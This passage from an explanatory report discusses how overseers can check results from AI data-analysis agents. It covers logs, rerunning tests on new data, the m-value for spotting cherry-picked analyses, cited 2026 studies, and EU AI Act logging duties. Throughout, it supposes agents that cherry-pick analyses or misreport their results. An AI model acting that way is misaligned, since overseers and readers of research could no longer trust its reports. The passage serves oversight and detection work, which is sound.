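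Complete logs may also contain medical records, trade secrets and private conversations. An operator can let outsiders see only the times, fingerprints and number of attempts. But in the example where the agent always ran five tests, knowing only the number of attempts left the overseer at 0.60, so outsiders would need an auditor with full access to confirm the results.

### Checking a result by running it again

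Repeating the investigation helps if it produces new data. In the five-test example, an overseer whose belief is 0.60 can order another test. Her belief will rise to 0.86 if the result is positive and fall to 0.27 if it is negative. If she instead repeats a calculation on the same data, she learns only whether the agent reported it correctly, because a cherry-picked calculation gives the same answer every time.

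*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers who use a model to produce or label data preregister their study for the next model released, since they cannot have tried different settings on a model they do not yet have. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents can produce many plausible positive results from analysis alone, and recommends new experiments designed to challenge a hypothesis.

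If new data are unavailable, the overseer can vary the analysis and see whether the reported result is typical. Miao and colleagues propose a measure called the m-value. They have agents run many analyses of the same data, discard those with major errors, and calculate the share whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one in the same direction. The m-value is twice that share, so if 2% of the analyses are at least as extreme, it is 0.04.

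For the immigration question, this took 4,392 acceptable analyses and cost about $100. The middle 95% of them ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. Of the analyses that human researchers had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, whereas random choice would produce 5%. Of the researchers' statistically significant analyses, 40% did. Significant results tend to be extreme anyway, but only 17% of the agents' significant analyses had m-values that low.

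A low m-value does not prove cherry-picking, since the best analysis of a dataset may be unusual. The m-value also depends on which analyses agents tend to run. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had AI models repeat a study that 164 human teams had carried out, and the models' results were distributed differently from the teams' results. An analysis that is typical of agents may therefore be rare among experts. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a blog post, adds that readers may lose a lot of nuance when they try to draw a conclusion from so many analyses.

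### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the provider to keep any logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law says otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the system.

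These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and in August 2027 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. A 2026 amendment postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

An agent that analyses data for a researcher will usually fall outside these rules. Even for a high-risk system, the three articles do not require a plan before each investigation or a count of abandoned attempts. An operator who kept logs for only six months could have deleted them by the time a journal published the paper and a reader asked how many analyses the agent had tried.
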